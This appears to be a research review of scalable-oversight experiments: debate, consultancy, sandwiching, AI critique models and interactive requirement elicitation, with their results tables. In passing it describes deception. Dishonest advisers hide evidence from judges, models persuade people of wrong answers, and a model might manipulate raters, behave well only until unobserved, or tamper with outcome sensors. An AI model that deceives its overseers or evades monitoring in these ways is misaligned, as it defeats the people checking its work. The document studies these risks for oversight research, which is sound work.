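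The group also chose its judges more carefully, trying out 32 freelancers and keeping the 16 who did best. They had up to five minutes for each judgment and could see the full story and the quotations. In one condition they also read the arguments, gave a first answer, and then answered again after reading the counter-arguments. In the other they saw the quotations without the arguments at both stages. They could abstain, and the payment made this worthwhile for anyone less than 60% sure, a threshold the group later raised to 75%.

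| Abstaining pays below | Judgment | Quotations only | Quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | First | 74.8% right, 17.1% wrong | 72.8% right, 20.4% wrong |
| 60% | After counter-arguments | 74.8% right, 17.5% wrong | 72.2% right, 20.7% wrong |
| 75% | First | 63.3% right, 13.7% wrong | 60.6% right, 13.3% wrong |
| 75% | After counter-arguments | 66.7% right, 13.7% wrong | 64.7% right, 13.3% wrong |

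None of the differences between judges with and without arguments is statistically significant. With so few judges, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from arguments, but the estimates slightly favor judges without them. Under the stricter payment, judges who gave an answer were right about 82–83% of the time with or without arguments.

Poor writing is an unlikely cause. Members of the team read four of the stories and rated the arguments about them, and every type of argument averaged above 7 out of 10. Between 85% and 90% of the counter-arguments clearly answered the argument they were attacking. The raters noticed that some questions asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story. Both answers to those questions could be partly right, so the writer with the correct one had less of an advantage.

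In an addition to the original post, Bowman wrote that the group was still broadly optimistic about debate, though not on this task with so little time and discussion. The group then changed the rules but kept the questions.

### Hiding the story

In the 2023 experiment, Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story. The judge saw only the question, the two answers, what the debaters wrote, and the passages they quoted. The software highlighted exact quotations, so debaters could not invent passages, though they could select misleading ones.

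Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with long experience of Jewish legal argument. They debated questions about science-fiction stories, using only questions that every careful reader in the QuALITY project had answered correctly and that needed more than a sentence or two of context.

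The judge began by giving a probability for each answer. Each debater then wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's. The judge could then comment, ask questions and demand particular evidence, and the debaters replied in turn. This continued until the judge decided to stop. Each speech was limited to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotation, so a round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story.

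The judge's score at the end was

*S* = log<sub>2</sub>(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops at once with 50% on each answer scores log<sub>2</sub>(0.5) = −1. Suppose a judge continues twice and ends at 90%. The score is −0.15 − 0.10 = −0.25 if the favoured answer is correct and −3.32 − 0.10 = −3.42 if it is wrong. If nine in ten such judgments are correct, the average is −0.57. Claiming 99% in the same situation would lower the average to −0.78, because the rare mistake becomes so expensive. Judges therefore did best by stating what they really believed, and by stopping when another round was unlikely to teach them much. Pay was hourly, and the scores counted only for a ranking among the participants.

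The group ran the same game with GPT-4 as the debaters, and ran consultancies with both people and GPT-4. The judges were always human.

| Format | Sessions | Judge correct | Average rounds | New quotation per round (limit 500 characters) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 |
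| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 |

Judges started close to chance, giving opening probabilities between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfect judge would reach only about 92.5% accuracy, because some questions were ambiguous or had a faulty answer key.

The difference between 84% and 74% has a p-value of 0.04, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With samples of this size, debate's true advantage could plausibly be from about zero to 21 percentage points. The debates were also only 68% as long as the consultancies and revealed less of the story on average (3.5% compared with 5.8%).

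The results look worse by score than by accuracy. Human debate was the only setting in which judges averaged better than −1, the score for stopping immediately at 50%. The penalty for continuing takes off only about 0.2 points over four rounds. Overconfidence lowered scores more, since a judge who was right 74% of the time and always said "74%" would score about −0.83 before the penalty. Even in human debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time. Bowman said in a talk on the results, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, that after several months of effort judges still confidently chose the wrong answer to 6 or 7% of the questions.

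### One question in four formats

To show how the formats differ, Michael and colleagues print all four sessions on a question where debate succeeded and human consultancy failed. The question is why Pashkov, a Soviet spy in the story, sells arms to two Cubans. The correct answer is that he wants to make them scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong answer is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans.

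In the human debate, the dishonest debater relied on Pashkov's remark that "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The honest debater quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, which he had taken from the Cubans, in a stolen car, and another in which the authorities find it. After three rounds the judge was 99% sure of the correct answer.

The human consultant had to defend the wrong answer and used the same remark. The judge was suspicious and asked what evidence the other side would offer. The consultant mentioned that the Cubans are arrested but left out the invoice in the car. The judge asked for the first and last lines of the story, for a summary, and for proof of Pashkov's intentions. After 11 speeches the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence and noted that evidence might still be hidden.

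The two GPT-4 debaters quoted the remark about disturbances in almost every speech. The one defending the wrong answer also brought up the planted invoice, which helped its opponent. The judge complained that they were going in circles and ended the session 65% confident in the correct answer. In the last session, GPT-4 was a consultant arguing for the correct answer, and its quotations about Pashkov's plans made the judge 99% confident in that answer.

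### GPT-4 as a poor liar

Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4 when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right less often when GPT-4 was honest (74%) than when it was dishonest (87%).

The likely reason is that its lies were easy to recognise. Judges learned to ask it about the other answer or for a summary of the whole story, and its replies often revealed that it was lying. They also learned to distrust speeches whose quotations had little to do with their claims. An honest GPT-4 consultant showed no such signs, so the judge could not be sure whether it was telling the truth or had not yet made a revealing mistake.

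It was a weak debater as well. It quoted less than half as much as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repeated, compared with 3% for people. On a scale from 1 to 5, judges gave it 1.6 for how well it answered its opponent, compared with 2.5 for people. A second debater helps little if it does not attack the first one's mistakes, and a consultant who cannot lie is not very dangerous, so it is unsurprising that debate and consultancy performed about equally well.

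Accuracy in debate was 78% with GPT-4 and 84% with skilled people, while accuracy in consultancy was 80% with GPT-4 and 74% with people. Neither difference is significant, but Michael and colleagues see a trend as debaters become more skilled. If it continued, debate would become more valuable as models became more capable. However, GPT-4 differed from the students in more than skill. Its developers had trained it to be helpful and honest, which may have made its lies less convincing. Michael and colleagues also acknowledge that better prompts might have brought out more of its ability.

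The finding about lying describes a model from 2023. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) had people answer quiz questions while chatting with a persuader. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, people chose that answer 45.7% of the time if the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 35.4% if the persuader was a person with a financial incentive to win. These were short general quizzes, so the rates are not comparable with those for the stories, but models are no longer worse than ordinary people at misleading someone in conversation.

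### Where the judges went wrong

Michael and colleagues read every human session in which the judge had chosen wrongly, and labelled the causes. A session could have several.

| Cause | Share of mistaken debates | Share of mistaken consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side did not present important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument by the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest side played on a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
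| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Honest side did not answer the opponent | 21% | 0% |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

Most of the debate mistakes look avoidable. A more skilled honest debater would have found the missing evidence, and a rule against stopping after the first round would have given both sides a chance to reply. In one debate, the judge stopped after one exchange, with 70% confidence in the wrong answer, because there was "likely to be no follow up". The two best judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged.

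The main problem in consultancy would probably get worse as consultants became better at lying, because they would also be better at hiding evidence. In feedback meetings, participants shared tricks such as claiming that the text contained nothing in favour of the other answer, or appearing cooperative when the judge became suspicious. Judges learned to demand that the consultant extend a quotation. They also learned to present their own version of the other side's story and see how the consultant reacted.

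However, the percentages come from only about 25 mistakes in each format. The prediction that debate improves with skill is also based mainly on the honest side, but a more skilled dishonest debater would find better lies. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 84% may be due to dishonest debaters who missed a winning strategy or gave up too easily. They did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, but a few quotations can often settle a dispute about a story, which was not true of the physics puzzles.

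The four formats were not fully comparable either. Human debates began in February 2023, but the group developed consultancy only in June and added GPT-4 in July. The participants changed over those months. By the time of the regular feedback meetings, they were well practised in human debates but still learning to judge consultancies and GPT-4, which may have favoured debate. Some questions and stories came up more than once. When Michael and colleagues allowed for differences between judges, the p-value for debate against consultancy rose to 0.0487. Six participants also belonged to the research team and knew what it hoped to find.

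Debate's advantage has some support from a judge without this history. In an online comment, Valentine, who worked on a later study of debates between language models, reported that GPT-4 was also more accurate on debates than on consultancies when it judged the transcripts of the human sessions. It also agreed with the human judges more often on debates. The check is unpublished, and GPT-4 may have seen the stories in training, but it suggests that the advantage did not depend only on how much practice the human judges had.

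### Why the result changed

The three experiments came from the same group and used questions from the same dataset, but almost everything else was different.

| | First experiment, 2022 | Second experiment, 2022 | 2023 experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | Full text for 90 seconds | Full text for 5 minutes per judgment | Only what the debaters quote |
| Exchange | One argument per side | Argument and counter-argument | As many rounds as the judge wants |
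| Judge can ask questions | No | No | Yes |
| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly competitive debaters |
| Judges | 194 crowdworkers | 16 selected freelancers | The same people as the debaters |
| Comparison | Quotations without arguments | Quotations without arguments | One adviser, wrong half the time |

The most important difference is probably that the 2022 judges could look for the answer in the story themselves, while the 2023 judges had to rely on the debate. The 2022 judges answered correctly about three-quarters of the time with the story and the quotations. Considering an argument that might be misleading left them less time to read. Michael and colleagues suspect that these judges paid the arguments little attention and learned more by skimming the story than from the debaters.

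Later papers describe the contrast in similar terms. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) attributes the success of debates about hidden texts to the evidence they bring to the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also contrast the short debates of 2022 with those in which only the debaters had the text. But their human judges became more accurate after reading debates about science and technology with no hidden text, so a hidden text cannot be essential. It may be enough that judges cannot quickly find the answer alone.

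The chance of another round may also have mattered. Writers in the first experiment never faced a reply, and writers in the second could make a false counter-argument that no one would correct. In the 2023 experiment, either debater could expect to be challenged until the judge was satisfied, which made lying riskier.

Questions from the judge probably helped less than one might think. Michael and colleagues found that in pilot debates without such questions, judges stayed confused about basic points and honest debaters stopped too early because they believed their case was already clear. But *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) tested language models on stories hidden from the judge and found that debate beat consultancy whether or not the judge took part in the discussion.

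The case for debating skill is weaker. The students had competitive debate experience, but the 2022 writers also produced arguments that the researchers rated highly, and the students missed important evidence in nearly half of the debates that the judge got wrong. Money is no better an explanation, because the freelancers and crowdworkers earned a bonus for every success, while the 2023 participants competed only for a place in a ranking. The 2023 judges did get months of practice and feedback, which the crowdworkers did not. The choice of questions may also have contributed, because requiring every careful reader to agree on the answer would have removed many of the questions of interpretation that had caused problems in the second experiment.

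The experiments also measured different benefits. The 2022 experiment tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the quotations from both sides. The 2023 experiment tested whether two opposing debaters are better than one unreliable adviser, and no judge saw the quotations without the arguments. The advantage of debate cannot be explained by how much the debaters quoted, because human consultants quoted more per round and their judges still did worse. But a consultant quotes only what suits one answer, while two debaters quote the best evidence for both. A judge who saw only the debaters' quotations might have done about as well as one who read the whole debate.

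## Sandwiching experiments with human participants

In the debates at New York University, the debaters were people who had read the story. In sandwiching, a language model has the knowledge that the participants lack, and experts take no part until they check the result. Cotra proposed the design in March 2021, and Bowman and colleagues published the first experiment explicitly based on it in November 2022.

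### Cotra's case for early practice

Cotra wanted researchers to work with models that were already better than some people at a task but did not reliably use that ability. GPT-3's health advice was her starting example. She was interested in "fuzzy" tasks, such as giving advice or writing stories, where no simple formula can provide the reward. She was less interested in systems such as AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. It plays better than any human, but it learns from the results of its games, so nobody has to judge its moves.

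She argued mainly that people should start practising this kind of supervision while mistakes do little harm. Teams would learn practical skills, such as training raters and combining their judgments. They might also discover a general method, or find out that a proposed one fails. Even if they did neither, better-supervised models could help with research and forecasting by the time more dangerous systems arrived.

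The closest precedent was a 2020 project at OpenAI led by Christiano, which used human feedback to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. The model's summaries were better than those the posts' authors had written. However, the raters could recognise a good summary without help. Cotra wanted people to train a model to improve beyond the point where they could recognise the improvement unaided.

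This sounds much like ordinary product development, and Cotra tried to distinguish the two. She said researchers should improve a model without making it larger, choose hard tasks over profitable ones, and look for methods that would carry over to other subjects. She also considered whether impressive results would attract more investment in AI. She estimated that the world spent about a hundred times as much on AI as on this kind of research, so an extra dollar of research would have to attract about $100 of AI investment to speed up both by the same proportion. She thought this unlikely but still counted it as a reason for caution.

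### Objections and replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, then both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented on a draft. Yudkowsky was more hopeful about the proposal than about most work in the field, mainly because it drew attention to the larger problem that GPT-3 contained a great deal of medical knowledge, but nobody knew where it was or how to make the model use it. He doubted that feedback from outside the model would be enough, and preferred methods that examined what the model was computing.

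Yudkowsky also warned against trusting a successful sandwiching experiment too far. It might have succeeded only because the model was too weak to work out how to manipulate its raters, because training pushed it only gently towards answers they liked, or because the test resembled the training too closely. The method could then fail with a more capable system that did not meet one of these conditions. He wanted researchers to list such conditions alongside their results.

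Cotra agreed that the question was broader than human feedback, and she changed the draft to leave room for other approaches. She remained more optimistic than Yudkowsky that success would carry over to more capable models. If the same tools worked in several subjects and for people of different abilities, she saw no particular reason for them to stop working when a model went from slightly worse than the best experts to slightly better. But this does not fully answer Yudkowsky, because a model could learn to manipulate raters well before or well after it overtakes the experts. Cotra conceded that her projects were not designed to catch a model that behaves well only until it can get away with misbehaving. She expected milder forms of such behaviour to appear first, so that researchers could study them.

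Hubinger worried that a team building a good medical adviser would waste much of its time on details specific to medicine. He preferred that people work directly on making GPT-3 answer truthfully. Cotra replied that a project about honesty would probably end up correcting mistakes that people could already see, while the interesting part was getting a model to add to what its trainers knew. Hubinger said this made him more convinced, although he still expected a lot of useless engineering.

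After publication, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that people have faced this problem for centuries without solving it. He gave the example of a business owner who knows little law and hires a lawyer who does not know exactly what the owner wants. The contract they produce is usually worse than one written by an owner who is also a legal expert. Wentworth expected most impressive-looking solutions to avoid the hard part, and insisted that neither the experts nor their data be used in training. Cotra agreed with this rule, but thought researchers had tried too little to know how hard the problem was. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out that a business owner who spent a year studying the relevant law might do as well as the expert. That would be too expensive in ordinary life, but methods such as amplification are meant to achieve something similar with AI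 help.

Abram Demski, another researcher, questioned whether GPT-3 had medical knowledge to extract. It might represent the truth about medicine separately from what confused people say about it. Or it might have stored sound advice and nonsense with nothing to tell them apart, in which case laypeople would need an outside source of truth to get good advice from it. An experimenter therefore has to show that the model can do the task, because otherwise a failure may be due to the model's ignorance rather than the oversight method.

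### Requirements for an experiment

In the discussion that followed, researchers identified four things a sandwiching project needs:

- **A trustworthy measure of success.** Experts or an answer key must be able to show whether the non-experts succeeded.
- **A model that can outperform the non-experts.** They may lack knowledge of the subject, or the experimenters may limit their time or what they can read.
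- **Room for improvement.** Simple methods must fall short, mainly because the model does not apply what it knows. The clearest case is one where a larger model does no better.
- **A plausible method to try.** It should be as simple as possible, even if it would not work for every task or for much stronger models.

One suggested project shows how hard it is to meet all four. A model reads a long document and answers questions about it, while each rater sees only about 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) at a time. People who read the whole document can easily check the answers. The project also has a natural method to try, in which one model finds the passage that best supports an answer and another, trained on the raters' judgments, decides whether the passage does support it. But the raters' disadvantage is artificial, and a larger model might fix most of the mistakes without better supervision.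 Experiments that give people too little time to read a story from QuALITY have the same two weaknesses.

### The first experiment

In the full version of sandwiching, the non-experts would keep training or adjusting a model until they were convinced it was reliable. The experts would then compare it with a model trained under their own supervision. Bowman and colleagues instead kept the model fixed, so participants could only talk to it, and replaced the experts with an answer key. Keeping the model fixed makes success harder because it rules out many methods. Using an answer key makes the experiment much cheaper but limits it to questions that already have agreed answers.

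The model was an assistant that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful. It had 52 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. One task used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which come largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The other used QuALITY and gave participants five minutes per question, which was not enough time to read a whole story.

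The data-labelling company Surge AI recruited five participants for each task. The participants answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. In the assisted part, they could talk to the model however they liked and restart the conversation at any time. They gave an answer and their confidence in it, and then saw the correct answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In its best setting, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times and based its answer on the version that an automatic scorer rated highest.

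| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| People alone, answers combined | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, best setting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, answers combined | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (estimate) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

On both tasks, people using the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone in its best setting. The performance gap recovered is the share of the distance between a baseline and a ceiling that a method closes. Bowman and colleagues do not calculate this share, but their figures make it possible. On MMLU, experts were estimated to score 24.4 points higher than the model's best setting, and people using the model closed 9.8 points of that gap, or 40%. On QuALITY, they closed 9.9 of 26.6 points, or 37%. Combining participants' answers, with more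 weight on confident ones, raises these shares to 51% and 72%.

These percentages depend on the baseline. When the baseline is the model's direct answers, individual participants closed 55% of the gap on MMLU and 51% on QuALITY. The ceilings are also rough. The 90% ceiling for MMLU is the test creators' guess at how a committee of experts would do, and the 93.5% for QuALITY comes from readers with no time limit. A score based on 100 questions is also uncertain by several points.

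The results cover only four people per task, because Bowman and colleagues dropped one from each group. Without help, the person dropped from the MMLU group had scored 84% and the person dropped from the QuALITY group 89%, both better than the model's best score. They seemed to be unusually good at trivia and speed-reading, though Bowman and colleagues could not completely rule out cheating. Removing them made sense because the design requires people who know less than the model, but it also made it harder to see cases in which the model didn't help. On MMLU, the remaining four people's combined answers were already as accurate as the model in its best setting, so as a group they were hardly below the model.

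### Strategies and confident mistakes

On MMLU, participants learned to trust the assistant on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Many first asked it to define the terms in a question, so that they would not start with its possibly wrong answer in mind. They also asked whether each option was true or false, restarting the conversation each time, and compared the replies. When someone corrected a mistake, the assistant usually accepted the correction and became useful again, but it also accepted false corrections.

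With the stories, participants asked the assistant for quotations and checked them against the text. Even a paraphrase often contained a distinctive word, such as "Jupiter", that they could search for. The assistant was less helpful with questions of interpretation, where it tended to invent details. Judges in the QuALITY debates also found quotations more useful than arguments.

Showing participants the correct answer after each question is the clearest departure from Cotra's design. It let them learn which strategies worked, whereas in real oversight nobody could tell them. Bowman and colleagues included this feedback to encourage people to experiment, and planned to use separate practice tasks in later work. The feedback doesn't seem to have raised scores much. Between the first and second halves of the assisted questions, accuracy improved by an average of 0.7%, and three of the eight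 participants did not improve.

Overconfidence was a bigger problem. With the model's help, average confidence rose from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. These averages are close to the actual accuracy, but the most confident answers were much less reliable than they seemed. On 84 MMLU questions, the group's combined confidence reached the maximum of 99%, yet about 16 of those answers (19%) were wrong. On QuALITY, the group was equally confident about 89 questions and got about 11 of them wrong. Some participants accepted plausible but false claims because they did not know enough to check them. Confident errors matter most for oversight because people are unlikely to recheck answers they are sure about.

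The assistant in the experiment made mistakes but was not trying to mislead participants. People can often catch mistakes by asking the same question twice, but a deliberately deceptive model could keep its answers consistent. Bowman and colleagues note that debate would be a more demanding test, because a model defending the wrong answer has an incentive to make the most convincing false case.

Other studies of people working with AI were less encouraging. *Confirmation bias* (2025) contrasts the success of these teams with research in which the benefits depended heavily on the task. Bowman and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which simple explanations from an AI system made people trust it too much and reduced the team's accuracy. The participants in Bowman and colleagues' own experiment may have done better because they could ask questions.

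### Models that point out flaws

In two experiments at OpenAI, a model criticised a piece of work and a person decided which criticisms were right. Neither experiment is full sandwiching, because the people could in principle have found the flaws themselves, but both had to find a way to check whether the model was actually helping.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, used summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In one example, the summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism is that the kingdom is part of a video game. A model wrote some of the summaries, people wrote some honestly, and people wrote others with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Raters listed as many flaws as they could find, either alone or with up to eight criticisms from the model, which they could use, edit or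 ignore.

With help, raters found about 50% more flaws without spending noticeably more time on each one. They criticised 78% of the model's own summaries, up from 54%, and the average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Because people who see many criticisms might accept bad ones, the writers of the misleading summaries, who knew which flaws they had planted, checked the results. Raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it.

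The share of criticisms that these writers considered valid hardly changed, at 71% with help and 73% without. But there were more criticisms in total with help, and the number of valid ones per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. This implies that the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.2 to 0.4.

Larger models criticised their own summaries better, even though those summaries were harder to fault. But models were often better at recognising flawed answers than at explaining what was wrong with them, and Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that larger models closed this gap. A model may therefore detect a problem without reporting it. Saunders and colleagues also believed that models had only recently become large enough to criticise realistic work, which supports the view that experiments of this kind had to wait for better models.

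*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) tested critiques of computer code rather than summaries. Its critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 trained with RLHF. In one example, a program was supposed to open files only in a folder called "/safedir", but it just checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would also pass the check.

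To create training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and confirmed that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and a reward model learned to predict the ratings. The critiques were easier to judge because the contractors knew where the bug was. Without a known bug, a contractor might approve an obscure but false complaint, or fail to notice that a critique had missed the most serious problem.

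CriticGPT found many more of the inserted bugs than contractors reviewing the same code. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and took about 50 minutes per example. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' lower performance mainly to shorter reviews, followed by gaps in their knowledge, such as unfamiliar Python libraries. On code with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred the model's critique to a person's 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless, mostly in tasks other than coding.

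CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques identified more real bugs but also included more false ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this trade-off, but not remove it, by generating many critiques and choosing one based on its predicted rating and the number of problems it listed. Contractors who started from the model's critique often deleted some of its comments. The resulting critiques contained fewer invented bugs than the model's own and caught a similar number of real ones. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* reports that another contractor preferred critiques written with CriticGPT's help to those written by an unassisted person more than 60% of the time.

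The people in this experiment mostly helped by removing false alarms, since the model was already better at finding bugs. An invented bug is often easy to rule out by running the code. In subjects where criticisms can't be checked so directly, a confident but false one could do more harm. The contractors came from the group that rated answers for ChatGPT, which makes the setting more realistic than a quiz. Even so, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI developer using scalable oversight protocols in production.

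### Non-experts and software requirements

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applied sandwiching to people who want a website but cannot write a professional description of what it should do. Such a user might ask only for a recipe-sharing platform. A model then has to produce a full requirements document, from the main functions to business rules and design.

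Their method divides the document into a tree of small decisions. For each decision, the model asks the user to choose between options or rank them, and the user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". The model summarises the user's preferences so far and uses them to revise the remaining questions. This is meant to catch misunderstandings before the model builds anything, whereas debate and critiques usually deal with finished work.

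Zhou and colleagues tested this on 37 websites. For each one, a language model wrote a detailed requirements document based on the real site, and they treated that document as the user's true intention. The score was the share of those requirements that the new document met.

| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Ordinary conversation | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
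| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's headline improvement of 54% is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, measured against ordinary conversation, which did worse than asking no questions at all. Measured against the coding tool, the improvement is 19% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and only about 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even the best documents missed a third of the requirements, so the paper's description of them as expert-level is generous.

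Zhou and colleagues mostly used language models in place of human participants. One model played the non-expert user, and another replaced the expert in scoring the documents. They also hired one human non-expert, who worked through ten cases with GPT-5. The score rose as this person answered more questions, which is encouraging but very little evidence about people.

The task also differs from Cotra's medical example because a patient doesn't know which treatment is right, whereas a person who wants a website is the authority on what they want and only struggles to express it. Better questions can solve that problem without doing much to help a patient identify the right treatment. Zhou and colleagues also trained the questioning model with a reward for avoiding "don't care" answers, and its documents improved slightly. But people can judge whether a question matters to them much more easily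 than whether a diagnosis is correct.

### When the model passes the experts

Sandwiching only works while experts are better than the model. On MMLU, the 2022 assistant scored more than 20 points below the estimate for experts. GPT-4 scored about 86% in 2023, and by the end of 2024 the best models had reached about 90%, which matched that estimate. In an experiment with a current model and these questions, non-experts would have little to do except accept the model's answers.

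Cotra's example has changed as well. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* described a system that diagnoses simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. The system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while generalist doctors with reference materials were right on 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

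In a sandwiching experiment on these cases, general practitioners would now count as non-experts. Specialists might still be able to check the results. The news site TechCrunch pointed out that cases this difficult usually go to specialists or teams of doctors, who did not take part in the comparison. Diagnosis is also only part of medicine, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. But far fewer people are now qualified to check such a system than when Cotra wrote about GPT-3.

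Once the model is better than the specialists too, disagreements between laypeople and specialists become hard to interpret. Suppose laypeople use a model to reach one diagnosis and a specialist prefers another. The laypeople may have missed the model's mistake, or they may be right and the specialist wrong, so researchers can no longer tell from the experiment whether the oversight method worked.

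Experimenters can avoid this by using an older model or one they have deliberately weakened. This restores the expert check, but the results then come from a model less capable than the ones that need supervision. Computers can also verify some answers in mathematics and programming. But human supervision matters least where an automatic check is enough to train the model, so Cotra excluded such tasks.

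For other subjects, researchers can sometimes learn the answer by waiting. Cotra suggested training one model on people's judgments to predict share prices and comparing it with another trained on actual prices over the following year. The diagnosis cases are similar because each has an expected answer that researchers can use to score the system, even if few doctors could find it from the same information. However, many decisions have no clear outcome, or one that arrives too late. Cotra also warned against relying on outcomes to train much more capable systems, because they might interfere with the cameras and sensors that people use to measure those outcomes.

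Planted errors are another substitute. The writers of misleading summaries and the contractors who inserted bugs did not have to be better than the model at finding flaws, because they already knew which ones they had created. This method can still work after a model becomes better than the experts at reviewing. But it measures only whether people catch errors that someone thought to plant. A very capable model's own mistakes may look different, especially if it is trying to hide them.

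Experts may also be able to check part of an answer when none of them can check all of it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses complementary labels, which identify a wrong answer without giving the right one. For example, a heart specialist may be sure that a patient does not have a heart condition without knowing what the patient does have. Suppose each question has four options and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. When the model is wrong, it chooses the excluded option a third of the time, so if it chooses the excluded option on 10% of the questions, it is wrong on about 30% of them. The estimate needs more questions than a normal test, and it still depends on experts who can reliably rule something out.

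Cotra's most general suggestion was to give experts and laypeople the same AI help and have each group train a model. If the help makes up for the laypeople's lack of knowledge, the two models should behave alike. A difference between them would show that expertise still mattered. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because the same assistant could have misled both groups in the same way.

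## Human judges of debates between language models

In a debate, the model arguing for the wrong answer tries to mislead the judge, unlike the assistant in the 2022 sandwiching experiment. When people first judged debates between models, in 2023, GPT-4 was too bad at misleading them for the results to show much about debate itself. Later experiments used better debaters, and some replaced stories hidden from the judges with subjects the judges already had opinions or false beliefs about.

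### The same stories with better debaters

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) kept the hidden stories and two-answer questions of the 2023 experiment but used only language models as debaters. Each debate had three rounds. Both debaters wrote at the same time, so neither could answer the other's latest argument until the next round. A debater had 150 words per round and a consultant had 300, which limited every transcript to 900 words. As in 2023, software marked exact quotations, and judges were instructed to trust only those.

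In the main experiment, two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated each other. To make them more persuasive, Khan and colleagues used best-of-*N* sampling, which improves a model's debating without further training. Each debater wrote 16 versions of every argument. GPT-4-Turbo, this time without access to the story, then estimated how likely each version was to convince a judge, and the debater submitted the one with the highest estimate. The consultants used the same method.

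The human judges were 21 paid annotators, chosen from 30 for how often they agreed with one another and how well they explained their decisions. Choosing them for accuracy would have required the correct answers, which nobody would have in real oversight. After five weeks of trial batches, the judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate | Full story |
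|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 | 92.5 |
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 | At least 89 |

Debate closed about 60% of the gap between a model judge without help and one with the full story. The share for people is less certain, because the 89% accuracy for people with the story comes from Pang and colleagues' readers and covers all the hard questions, while Khan and colleagues kept only those that every careful reader had answered correctly. Debate closed 97% of the gap if people with the story would score 89% on these questions, and 70% if they would score 100%. The 60% accuracy for people without help is also a rough estimate, because it comes from a separate batch of 24 questions.

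Human judges could question the models in half of their sessions and only read a finished transcript in the other half. They were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in both settings. The difference was clearly significant for finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and narrowly significant when judges could ask questions (p = 0.048). Judges were equally accurate in debates with and without questions, which surprised Khan and colleagues because judges can use questions to steer a debate towards whatever is still unclear.

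The judges also knew fairly well when they might be wrong. People had been overconfident in 2023, but these judges were slightly underconfident about debates. Discarding the verdicts on finished debates in which judges were less than 75% confident would have left 65% of the questions, with 94% of them answered correctly. Model judges given the same transcripts were overconfident.

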